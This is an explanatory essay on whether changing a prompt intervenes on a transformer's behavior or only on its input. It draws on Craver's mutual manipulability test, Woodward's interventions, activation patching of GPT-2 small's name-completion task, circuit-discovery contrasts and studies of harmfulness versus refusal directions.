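# Whether changing a prompt intervenes on a transformer's behavior or only on its inputs

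## Prompt experiments and the two-way test for parts of a mechanism

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts what comes next in a text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it favors "Mary". To learn how it does this, researchers often run a second text that differs in some chosen respect through the same model and compare what happens inside. For example, they might replace the second "John" with "Alice", so that no name appears twice and nothing in the sentence makes Mary a likelier recipient than John.

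A prompt is the text given to a model, and a pair like this is a prompt contrast. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two attention heads in GPT-2 small (small processing units that carry information from one word to another) that link the second "John" back to the first. When "Alice" replaces the second "John", there is no earlier occurrence to link to. Suppose an experimenter records one of these heads on both prompts and sees its activity differ. She may have changed the model's behavior, so that it stopped picking out the recipient and the head's activity changed along with it. Or she may have changed only the text, and the head, which operates between the text and the prediction, responded to that change.

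Whether changing a prompt intervenes on a model's behavior or only on its input matters because philosophers of science have a two-way test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, and half of that test is to change the behavior and observe the part. If changing a prompt intervenes on the behavior, interpretability researchers have been running that half for years. If it intervenes only on the input, their experiments merely resemble that half of the test, and the resemblance needs an argument. The researchers' own wording doesn't settle the question. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several ways to alter the Mary-and-John sentence and describes the switch to "Alice" as changing a name "to break the behaviour", but in every case the experimenter edits a sentence.

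### What happens inside the model

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer adds its output to the list's values. The running total is called the residual stream.

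Two kinds of part do the adding, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain. Attention heads, twelve to a layer in GPT-2 small, gather information from the current position and earlier ones and add it to the stream at the current position. After them comes a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on each position separately; the individual units inside it are neurons. If x is the stream as it enters a layer and h₁(x), …, h₁₂(x) are the outputs of that layer's heads, then the stream after the heads have done their work is

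x + h₁(x) + … + h₁₂(x)

and the MLP adds its own output to that. The value that a head or neuron takes on a given prompt is its activation. One trip from prompt to prediction is a forward pass. The trained weights stay the same from one pass to the next, so when an activation differs between two ordinary runs, the difference has to come from the prompts.

At the end of the pass the model converts the stream at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (softmax) turns them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so a single logit means little and the gap between two of them means a good deal. Wang and colleagues therefore measured the behavior by the logit difference:

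logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Its mean was 3.56 across 100,000 sentences that the team generated from fifteen templates. A score of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was more probable than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences.

That number is a fairly narrow measure of the behavior. It compares two names and ignores every other word the model might produce, and on average the right name got only 49% of the probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy by its own scoring. It still uses GPT-2 small and this task because the answers are easy to score and the sentences are easy to vary. The comparison can also favor one name regardless of who gave what to whom. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda notes that "John"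 is a more common token than "Mary" and that a fixed term in the model raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary". Averaging over pairs of sentences that swap the two names cancels this bias.

Edits to the prompt can also shift the score by degrees. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, so that both names occurred twice. The mean logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. In a control version with an extra mention of John instead, the score rose slightly. It is hard to deny that the experimenters altered what the model does, even though they only added a sentence to the prompt.

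Besides editing prompts, experimenters can study a component, meaning a head, neuron or MLP layer together with its activation, in three ways. Recording means reading an activation without disturbing it. Ablation means replacing an activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value. Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run with its value from a run on another prompt.

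All three use contrasts between prompts, and the choice of contrast determines what each can show. Nanda's worked example of patching uses "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and a version in which Mary gives the bag, so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". He points out that this pair can't show how the model recognizes that it should look for a name, because both prompts call for one. The "Alice" version instead removes the task, since no single name is the right answer. So if "she changed the behavior" is true of both experiments, it is true of them in different ways.

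### Phenomena, mechanisms and components

The philosophical test comes from work on neuroscience, and its usual examples are animals. For instance, a roundworm backs up when someone touches it on the head. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, call a response like this a phenomenon, meaning the thing to be explained. A mechanism is a collection of entities whose organized activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon. Its components are those entities and their activities, which here include sensory neurons that fire at the touch, motor neurons, and muscles. Many other parts of the worm are not components of this mechanism.

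On this view, a worm has separate mechanisms for backing up, feeding and so on, rather than a single mechanism, and which parts count depends on the activity being explained. The same is true of transformers. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the part of a model's computation responsible for some behavior, such as completing these sentences, so a vague description of the behavior leaves the circuit vague too.

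Philosophers have already argued for applying this vocabulary to neural networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that sufficiently complex AI systems are best studied as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into sub-functions, assigning these to parts and then manipulating the parts. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, make a similar case, arguing that inputs and outputs alone are too little evidence of what connects them. Two systems could give the same answers by very different means.

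A behavior can be explained by its parts or by its earlier causes. Craver and colleagues take this distinction from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who called the first kind of explanation constitutive and the second etiological. The worm's evolution and development are earlier causes of its reversal, and the neurons and muscles at work during the reversal are parts. For GPT-2 small, the training that fixed its weights is an earlier cause, and the heads and neurons that produce its behavior during the forward pass are parts.

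The prompt is hard to place. It exists before the pass begins and starts it, so it looks like an earlier cause. But we can't describe the behavior without mentioning the prompt. Wang and colleagues set out to explain something close to producing "Mary" in response to a sentence in which John appears twice, not just producing the word "Mary".

### Craver's two-way test

Carl Craver proposed his test, which he called mutual manipulability, in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Let S be the whole system and ψ (psi) the activity to be explained, and let X be a part and φ (phi) what that part does. As Craver and colleagues restate it, X's φ-ing is relevant to S's ψ-ing if three conditions hold:

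- X is part of S.
- Some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing.
- Some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

The changes must occur in the conditions relevant to the request for explanation, so changes that occur only in exotic circumstances don't count. They must also be "ideal interventions", a technical notion that causes much of the trouble.

Experiments on the second condition are bottom-up. A neuroscientist disables one of the worm's touch neurons to see whether the worm still reverses when touched, or stimulates the neuron with current to see whether the worm reverses without a touch. Experiments on the third condition are top-down. The neuroscientist taps the worm's head and records from the neuron while the worm reverses. Transformer experiments seem to divide the same way. Ablation and patching are bottom-up, and recording an attention head across a prompt contrast looks top-down.

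The "Alice" prompt also has a place in this scheme, though a less prominent one. In 2007 Craver mentioned experiments that suppress the behavior of the whole and then look for changes in the parts, but set them aside because neuroscientists rarely perform them. Craver and colleagues later treated this top-down inhibition as the control condition for top-down excitation. Such a control takes almost no effort with a language model, which may be why prompt contrasts are so common in this field.

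A bicycle brake shows why the test requires both directions. The phenomenon is that the bicycle slows when the rider squeezes the lever, and the question is which parts of the bicycle belong to the mechanism.

If a mechanic loosens the mudguard's fixings, the mudguard can slip and block the caliper, so that the pads no longer reach the rim. Because changing the mudguard has changed the braking, a researcher who ran only bottom-up experiments might count the mudguard as a brake part. But squeezing the lever does nothing to the mudguard's fixings, so the mudguard fails the top-down test.

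The speedometer shows the opposite pattern. It passes the top-down test because squeezing the lever lowers its reading every time, but it fails the bottom-up test because the brake slows the bicycle just as well with the speedometer switched off. The brake cable passes both tests, since squeezing the lever moves it and clamping it disables the brake.

Language model researchers know the speedometer problem well, though not by that name. They can often train a small classifier to identify a property of the prompt, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. Someone with good enough instruments might manage it, even though the pond makes no use of the word. A head whose activation differs between the "John" and "Alice" prompts may be like the cable or like the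 speedometer, and we can't determine which just by recording more activations.

The brake example makes the test look more decisive than Craver intended. Craver and colleagues insist that its conditions are sufficient for relevance but were never meant to be necessary. A part that passes in both directions is relevant, and a part that fails in both is irrelevant. If a part passes in only one direction, the test is inconclusive. Strictly, then, the test doesn't show that the mudguard is not part of the brake. We can settle that only because we know how a loose mudguard gets in the way. Similarly, failing one half of the test doesn't show that a transformer's head is idle, and the background knowledge that could settle the question is scarce.

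### Ideal interventions and Craver's gloss

The notion of an ideal intervention comes from James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The change must be surgical, meaning that if Y changes, it does so because X did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that an intervention I on X must meet to show anything about Y.

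- I alone fixes the value of X. Whatever normally determines X stops doing so.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Doctors who hand out an inert pill may see patients recover because of the attention, and the recovery is then no evidence for the pill.
- I does not itself come from something that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. Suppose an experimenter sets a barometer's dial by hand, but checks the air pressure first and sets it to match. Her dial will predict storms without causing any.
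- I leaves the other causes of Y alone, apart from those that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Bottom-up experiments on a transformer come reasonably close to this. Let X be a head's activation and Y the logit difference. When an experimenter overwrites the activation, its value no longer depends on the prompt in that run, and the change affects the output only through the head. The logic of the experiment is clear, though the new value may be unlike anything the model would produce by itself, as Ferrando and colleagues warn about ablation with zeros or noise.

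In the top-down test, the roles are reversed, so X is the behavior and Y is the head's activation. The second condition then requires the intervention to affect the head only through the behavior. If "the behavior" means the prediction, changing the prompt fails this condition because the head's activation is computed before the prediction. If it means the whole process from prompt to prediction, the head's activity is part of that process, and critics of Craver have concluded that requiring an ideal intervention is then incoherent.

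In *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini objects that the critics hold Craver to Woodward's definition of intervention, although Craver's book gives its own definition for parts and wholes. A commenter on the post replied that Craver's definition still forbids an intervention from changing both variables directly. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument, since that requirement causes the difficulty. Piccinini's more useful suggestion is that an experimenter can intervene on the input to the whole and let the effects spread to its parts.

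Craver had already written something close to that in 2007. In his example, the input is a stimulus to the cell before a nerve cell, and the output is the nerve cell's action potential. He explained that one intervenes on S's ψ-ing "by intervening to provide the conditions under which S regularly ψs". This is surely right as a description of what experimenters do. To make a worm reverse, they tap its head rather than act on the reversal directly, just as the cyclist squeezes a lever and the interpretability researcher types a sentence with "John" in it twice.

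Craver's sentence is ambiguous because "by" can express two different relations. When a gardener kills weeds by spraying them, the spraying causes their later death. When a committee member votes by raising her hand, the raised hand is the vote. If supplying a prompt is like spraying, the experimenter has intervened on a cause of the behavior, and a head could respond to that cause whether or not the behavior follows. If it is like raising a hand, supplying the prompt already counts as acting on the behavior, presumably because the prompt is part of what "the behavior" refers to.

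It also describes how to start an activity, which may not be the same as changing it. The "Alice" prompt removes the conditions under which GPT-2 small regularly picks out the recipient, and the model doesn't pick one out on that prompt. But when the original sentence is entered again, the model still favors "Mary", so in an ordinary sense its behavior never changed.

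## What a change of prompt sets directly

An experimenter who replaces the second "John" in a prompt with "Alice" directly changes only the text, and any changes in the model result from that. We need to know what she has changed in the text before asking whether she has changed the behavior. She has complete control of the text as a string of tokens, but much less control of it as a sentence in which a name does or doesn't repeat.

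### Setting the tokens

Write T for the sequence of tokens in the prompt, W for the trained weights and a for the activation of some head or neuron. Then

a = f(T, W)

where f stands for all the computation that leads up to that head or neuron. A token-level intervention sets T to a sequence of the experimenter's choosing and leaves W fixed. Running the same prompt twice gives the same activations, apart from the tiny rounding differences that some hardware introduces.

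Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention are hard to meet when the variable is a behavior but easy to meet when it is the token sequence. The experimenter types the tokens, so nothing else determines them. Her edit can affect a head only through the tokens, because the model receives nothing else, whereas a human subject might remember the previous trial or read the experimenter's face. Her reasons for picking "Alice" have no separate influence on the head. The only other cause of the activation is W, which she leaves unchanged. Few animal experiments come close to this, because earlier trials can affect later ones, as when the worm feels a second tap after already feeling the first.

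The edit's effects are also easy to trace in GPT-2 small. The Mary-and-John prompt has 14 tokens, and the second "John" is the tenth. The model's attention heads don't use later tokens, so the edit can't change activations at the first nine positions in any layer. It can affect the prediction only through the last five positions.

All this assumes that the new name has as many tokens as the old one. If it has one more, the experimenter also unintentionally shifts every later word by one position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, filters out pairs whose token counts differ. The sentence about Mary's good day that Wang and colleagues inserted mentioned Mary again and also shifted later words by lengthening the prompt. Their control sentence about John lengthened the prompt too, but the score didn't fall, so length is a poor explanation of the drop.

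### Setting a property

Researchers seldom care how a head responds to the word "Alice". They want to know how it responds to repetition, or to a change in who receives the drink. These are properties of the text, and a property is a function of the tokens:

P = g(T)

For repetition, g gives 1 if some name occurs twice and 0 if none does. Many prompts share each value. An experimenter can set P only by choosing a new text T that has the value she wants, and that choice also determines every other property of the text.

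Replacing a repeated "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition directly, in the way that raising a hand casts a vote. But the same edit also removes a man's name, adds a third person to the text, and may replace a common word with a rarer one. In other prompts, a single edit can also change the topic.

A property-level intervention on P is an edit that changes P but no other property of the text that could affect the outcome. The definition has to be limited to properties that could affect the outcome because every edit changes some other property, such as whether the text contains the word "Alice". A single pair of prompts therefore can't show that a head responds to repetition rather than to these particular names. A large set of pairs can show this if repetition changes in the same way in every pair while the names, objects and places vary without any pattern. So while one edit is enough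 for a clean token-level intervention, a property-level intervention usually takes many edits and some judgment about which other properties might explain the result.

The "John" and "Alice" pair passes the token-level test. At the property level, it holds the grammar, the setting and the first clause fixed, and averaging over many names would control for the giver's gender and how common each name is. Averaging can't control for the number of people. The template has three slots for names, so a version that repeats no name mentions three people, and a version that repeats one mentions two. However many names the experimenter tried, she would need a different template to distinguish a head that responds to repetition from one that responds to the number of people.

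Suppose she replaces the second "John" with "Mary" instead. The sentence still repeats a name and involves the same two people, but the right answer becomes "John". As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an edit like this changes both who the recipient is and where the recipient's name appears. She can keep the position the same by also swapping the names in the first clause, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Now the recipient is John and his name comes first, as Mary's did in the original. The giver has also changed, which is unavoidable with only two people in the sentence.

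Sometimes the model's output can distinguish between properties that a prompt edit changed together. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studies a model that has to name the larger of two numbers. If the original pair is 80 and 50, replacing 80 with 20 makes the second number win. The paper describes its prompt pairs as differing only in which number wins, but the first number also differs. When the researchers copied an internal state from the original run into the altered one, the model named the first number in the altered pair, which is 20 in this example. If the state had carried the winning number itself, the model should have named 80. The state apparently carried the information that the first number wins, and the model then output the number in that position.

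### Common ways to build a contrast

For the Mary-and-John sentence, the usual designs compare as follows. They assume that each name is a single token.

| Edit | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Word swap: the second "John" becomes "Mary" | Both people, length, grammar, the presence of a repeated name | Who gives, who receives, where the recipient's name stands |
| Broken repetition: the second "John" becomes "Alice" | First clause, length, grammar | Repetition, the giver, the number of people, whether there is one right answer |
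| Unrelated names: "Alice", "Bob" and "Carol" fill the three slots | Template and length | Every name, repetition, the number of people, whether there is one right answer |
| Noise on the second "John" | Every other token | The numbers that stand for one word, which no longer match any word |

(Researchers can also keep the sentence and change an instruction placed before it.)

The minimal word swap is the standard teaching example. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and tests which activations push the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Swapping the landmark also changes the city, country and century associated with it. Heimersheim and Nanda show how different edits to the Colosseum prompt pick out different properties. Translating the prompt into Italian changes the language but not the fact,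 while ending it with "in the country of" instead of "in the city of" changes which fact the model has to supply.

Unlike the other changes, noise alters a token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model assigns to it at the start, rather than the token itself. The experimenter adds random values to the embedding, and no text could produce the result. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether this matters by examining the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which attend from the end of the sentence to a name and copy it into the prediction. On 500 ordinary sentences, these heads gave the recipient's name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a word swap, the pattern was the same with the two people's roles exchanged. After noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 to the recipient and 0.21 to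 the giver.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the original activations of the heads that normally direct the name movers. After a word swap, this brought back the whole logit difference (1.04 on a scale where 1 is full recovery), but after noise it brought back only about half (0.49). So noise seems both to delete the information about who gave the drink and to leave the name movers in a condition that ordinary text doesn't produce, though Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for this tentative. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as a word swap did. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps wherever possible.

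Which word the experimenter edits matters too. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second mention of the giver, their test found only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause, almost every variant of the test found all three. Their explanation is that the first edit traces who or where the recipient is, and the second traces where the model handles the names themselves. That may well be right, but changing the first "John" and leaving the second also removes the repetition, a difference between the experiments that their explanation doesn't mention.

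Replacing the names with three unrelated ones removes everything the original sentence conveyed about who was who. The probability of the original recipient falls to 0.0005, compared with 0.03 after a word swap. Some heads in this circuit lower the score of the right answer, and restoring such a head can't push the probability much below 0.0005. The head therefore appears to do nothing when the result is measured as a probability, but the logit difference still shows its effect.

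### How the contrast shapes the circuit

It is fairly easy to see why the choice of contrast should affect which components end up in a circuit. EAP-IG, a widely used method for finding circuits, gives each connection between components a score. As Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, set it out, the score for each number that a connection carries is

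[a(x₁) − a(x₀)] × average sensitivity of the output to a

where x₁ is the original prompt and x₀ the contrasting one. If the contrast leaves an activation as it was, the first factor is zero and so is the score, even if the model could not do the task without that connection. Exact patching has the same blind spot, since replacing an activation with an identical one changes nothing.

*Query Circuits* (2025) compares two ways of corrupting multiple-choice questions. Relabeling the options from letters to numbers mostly reveals connections that match labels, while corrupting the question reveals connections between the question and the choices. Both circuits come from the same original prompts and have the same description, "answering multiple-choice questions". Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, remark that the contrasting prompt "essentially defines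 the task", and they use separate contrasts for the label and the content of the right answer. They also shuffled the labels while leaving the options in order. From the activations just after the last option, a simple classifier could identify the winning option but not its new letter, which became readable only near the point where the model answers.

A poorly matched contrast can make the search fail. Working with Google's Gemma-2-2B, *CircuitSteer* (2026) kept its target prompts fixed and varied only the comparison prompts. The targets for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, were multiple-choice questions. When the comparison prompts were ordinary web pages or encyclopedia articles, the method found nothing usable, because they differed from the targets in both sycophancy and format.

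The most reassuring result comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which studied how ESM-3, a transformer trained on proteins, fills in a missing amino acid by consulting another copy of the same segment elsewhere in the protein. The researchers spoiled the other copy in four ways, such as shuffling it or replacing each amino acid with a chemically similar one. The four edits yielded circuits of different sizes, but the smallest lay largely inside the others, and each worked about as well under the other edits as under its own. Of the neurons found by substituting similar amino acids, 83.29% were also found by shuffling. Spoiling a control stretch at the same distance on the other side harmed the predictions much less. All four edits remove the repeat, but each also disturbs something different, so their agreement is good evidence that the shared components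 respond to the repeat.

Circuits agree less when the wording of both prompts in a pair changes. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports a more demanding test, which checked whether a circuit found on one variant of a task could account for the model's performance on another. The variants came from four tasks and included changes such as naming three people instead of two or using the passive instead of the active. Out of 136 pairs of variants, circuits carried over in both directions in 43, in one direction in 86 and in neither in 7. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, circuits did not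 carry over in both directions in any of the seven pairs tested.

Differences between circuits do not always reflect differences in how the model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the words were in a simple copying task. Their 75 circuits, from five models, looked specialized for rare or common words but worked almost interchangeably. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches gave different circuits even when the words were equally common. The near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues report is therefore weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it seems, because overlap is a poor guide to function. The failures that Rai and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because their tests measured what the circuits could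 do.

One practical response is to standardize the contrasting prompts. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a benchmark that assigns fixed contrasting prompts to each original prompt, so that researchers test their methods on the same comparisons. This makes the scores comparable, but a circuit that scores well is still specific to the contrast used.

### Harmful requests and refusals

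Some properties of a prompt normally vary with the model's response to it. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so switching from one kind of request to the other usually changes both the harmfulness of the input and whether the model refuses. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, averages a model's activations over 450 harmful prompts, subtracts the average over 450 harmless ones, and calls the result a refusal direction. But the result would look similar if the activations tracked harmfulness and not refusal. The two sets of prompts also come from different datasets, so the difference may partly reflect how their compilers write.

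Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where models mistakenly refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. They used the ordinary cases (harmful and refused, harmless and accepted) to define two clusters of activations, then checked which cluster each mistaken case fell into. They did this at both the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole input, which comes after some formatting markers.

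At the end of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the whole input, they grouped by whether the model accepted or refused. Comparing ordinary harmful and harmless requests would have shown a difference at both positions without revealing that the two differences were of different kinds.

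In a forum post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the team raises a worry about the second result. The activations at the final position may still reflect harmfulness, and the model may have misjudged the requests it wrongly refuses or accepts. Sorting requests by the model's response can't rule this out, because the experimenter doesn't set the response, and requests that receive the same response may have something else in common, such as alarming words in an innocent question.

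Zhao and colleagues also intervened directly on the model's activations. From each of two token positions they computed a direction, a pattern that can be added to the activations, with one direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so that a model that judged a request harmful had to give the agreeable-sounding answer. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They also report that the two directions were close to perpendicular in one model, Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of around 0.1.

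The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence than the "Certainly", because if the refusal direction promotes words like "No", it would preserve that answer whatever it did to the model's assessment of harm. The results on harmful requests help, because adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and a signal of harm should do the opposite. Still, answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. A LessWrong commenter, jamies, asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between the two words, and that experiment seems worth running.

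Later work supports the separation. *HARC* (2026) also describes distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used a linear readout of the activations to tell harmful from harmless requests in 12 models, including base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. This is what one would expect if models represent harmfulness as a property of the text whether or not they refuse. However, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a forum post on a similar project, warns that such readouts can rely on superficial cues in the wording, in which case they may track something closer to the presence of alarming words.

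The same sorting would be possible for GPT-2 small, although it makes few mistakes on the plain Mary-and-John sentences. The version with an extra mention of Mary is more promising, because the model gets far more of those wrong. An experimenter could compare heads on the model's successes and failures while keeping the template and the pattern of repetition the same. At least some of the names, objects or places would have to change, because with fixed weights the same tokens always lead to the same prediction.

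## Four things that "the behavior" can mean

Because the same tokens always lead to the same prediction, one line can describe a whole forward pass:

y = f(w, x)

Here x is the prompt, w is the set of trained weights, f is the computation the transformer's design specifies, and y is the prediction. When a researcher reports that a new prompt changed the model's behavior, "behavior" could mean at least four things related to this line.

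| Sense of "behavior" | For the Mary-and-John prompt | What would count as changing it | What a new prompt does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | GPT-2 small picks out the recipient on this run | Getting the model to do the task when it otherwise wouldn't, or stopping it | Can start or stop it |
| Output | The prediction y on this run | Getting a different prediction | May change it |
| Mapping | The pairing of every possible prompt with a prediction, which w fixes | Getting at least one prompt to lead to a different prediction | Leaves it alone |
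| Process | Everything the model computes between x and y on this run | Getting some step to come out differently | Replaces it with another run |

### Occurrence and output

The occurrence and the output can each change without the other, though they are easy to confuse. If the experimenter renames Mary and John as Anna and Peter, the top prediction should change from "Mary" to "Anna", but the model still picks out the recipient. If the model happened to rank "Mary" first on the "Alice" prompt, perhaps because it slightly favors the first name in a sentence, the top prediction would be the same as on the original prompt. But the model wouldn't be picking out the recipient, because the "Alice" sentence doesn't single one out.

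Whether the occurrence took place also depends on what counts as doing the task. If the model only has to rank the right name above the wrong one, the inserted sentence about Mary's good day prevented the occurrence in almost a quarter of Wang and colleagues' sentences. If the model has to reach the answer by the usual steps, we can't tell from the scores alone how often the occurrence was prevented.

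The output is less open to interpretation, but almost any edit changes it. GPT-2 small's prediction is a list of about 50,000 probabilities, and replacing "store" with "shop" would probably shift many of them slightly. Researchers therefore summarize the list with a number such as the logit difference, and when they say the output changed, they usually mean that this number did.

Philosophers have also considered several of these candidates. In *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, Kaiser and Krickel (2016) asked what kind of thing a phenomenon must be if a mechanism's parts are to explain it. They reject the view that it is the mechanism's end state. For example, two daughter cells exist only after a cell has divided, so the steps of the division are causes of there being two cells, and explaining the two cells by those steps is an etiological explanation. The same reasoning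 applies to the prediction y. A head runs before the prediction exists, so if the prediction is the phenomenon, the head is one of its causes rather than one of its parts.

Kaiser and Krickel also hold that phenomena are primarily particular happenings, such as one rat finding its way through a water maze, and that general claims about rats describe many such happenings. This makes "changing the occurrence" a slightly odd phrase for a transformer. A neuroscientist can press on a worm midway through its reversal and alter that same reversal. Prompting can't alter a forward pass already under way, because the prompt is complete before the pass begins, so a prompt contrast always compares two separate runs.

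I put limited weight on this, because Woodward's theory concerns variables, which can take different values on different runs. Let O be 1 when the model does the task and 0 when it doesn't. The "Alice" edit then changes O from 1 to 0, in the same sense that the drug in a drug trial changes whether patients recover.

### Mapping and process

The mapping covers every prompt at once. GPT-2 small favors "Mary" on the original prompt, and the "Alice" prompt gives it no comparable basis for favoring her. Both facts were true of the model before anyone typed either sentence. Switching prompts selects a different entry in the mapping but leaves the mapping unchanged, just as looking up a second word leaves a dictionary unchanged. To change the mapping, the experimenter would have to change w. Baumgartner and Casini (2025) use this point in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* to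 object to Craver's later work.

A mapping resembles what philosophers call a disposition, such as the fragility of a glass that never breaks. A copy of GPT-2 small on an idle hard drive still has its mapping, though no head is active. Kaiser and Krickel argue that dispositions can't be phenomena for this reason. On the view they are working with, a mechanism consists of things that are actually happening, and these can make up the breaking of a glass but not its fragility. We explain the fragility by citing further dispositions, such as how easily the bonds between molecules break.

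They concede that philosophers with a different view of mechanisms would disagree, and interpretability researchers might well side with those philosophers. A claim such as "this head copies whichever name it attends to" describes a disposition, since it covers what the head would do on many prompts. Researchers combine such claims to explain how a model would handle a whole class of sentences, which is a region of the mapping. Variengien and Winsor even define a task as a set of pairs of a prompt and its right answer. So it is reasonable to want the mapping explained. But recording a head on two prompts shows only what it did on those two occasions, and the experimenter has to generalize from them to the disposition.

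The process is the sequence of activations that leads from this prompt to this prediction. A new prompt replaces it with another process, though the two may share much. For example, the runs on the "John" and "Alice" prompts share every activation before the edited name.

This sense is closest to Kaiser and Krickel's own view that a phenomenon is an object engaged in something that takes time, such as a muscle fiber contracting. They prefer this to the view that a phenomenon is just an input together with an output, and they use the action potential as an example. A nerve cell could in principle receive the usual stimulus and activate its neighbors without the usual pattern of voltage along the way, and that pattern is part of what neuroscientists want to explain. A language model could likewise favor "Mary" by searching an enormous table of memorized sentences. If its predictions matched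 GPT-2 small's exactly, it would have the same mapping and the same output on every run but a different process.

### Two runs that differ only in the dice

These definitions are hard to apply when the prompt stays the same but the model's next word changes. Chatbots often give different replies to the same message, and one common reason is that the software picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns.

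Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, wrote this procedure as a set of equations that keeps the random part separate from the rest. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and nothing in that computation is random. The software then draws a random number u(v) for each token v, from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and emits

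the token v with the largest value of logit(v) + u(v)

Choosing this way gives each token the probability that the softmax function assigns to it. In an example with only two candidate tokens, "Mary" has a logit of 3.56 and "John" has a logit of 0. This gap is the average on the Mary-and-John sentences. On one run, the software adds random numbers of −0.5 to the logit for "Mary" and 1.0 to the logit for "John". The totals are 3.06 and 1.0, so it emits "Mary". On the next run, the random numbers are −0.9 and 3.1, so the totals are 2.66 and 3.1 and it emits "John". Over many runs, the software would emit "John" about 3% of the time.

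Disagreement is much more common when the next word can be any word in the vocabulary. The right name gets 49% of the probability on average. On a prompt where "Mary" has that probability, two runs would disagree about half the time on whether the next word is "Mary".

Did the behavior differ between the two runs? Every head, neuron and MLP layer had exactly the same activation on both, and so did the logits. If the output is the emitted token, it changed. If the output is the distribution, meaning the whole list of probabilities, it didn't. Whether the occurrence changed depends in the same way on whether doing the task means emitting "Mary" or favoring her. The process was the same up to the distribution and differed only if we count the random draw as its last step. As for the mapping, the prompt and the weights fix a distribution but not a token. To get a mapping that ends in a token,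 we have to add the random numbers as an extra input:

emitted token = s(f(w, x), u)

where s is the rule for choosing.

Conversely, the prediction can change a lot without changing the emitted word. Under greedy decoding, the software always emits the most probable token. Wang and colleagues' extra sentence about Mary took the right name, "Mary", from about 35 times as probable as the wrong one to about 3.4 times. In a choice between the two names, greedy decoding would emit "Mary" either way.

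Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a language model, which takes in a prompt and returns a distribution, from a language model system, which adds a way of choosing tokens and perhaps tools or further models. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for circuits, explains why the model returns the distribution it does. They also write that "only systems behave", so by their usage a model that returns probabilities has no behavior until someone attaches a sampler to it. Few interpretability researchers talk that way, but the division seems right. The heads were the same in both runs, so no fact about them can explain why one run gave "Mary" and the other "John".

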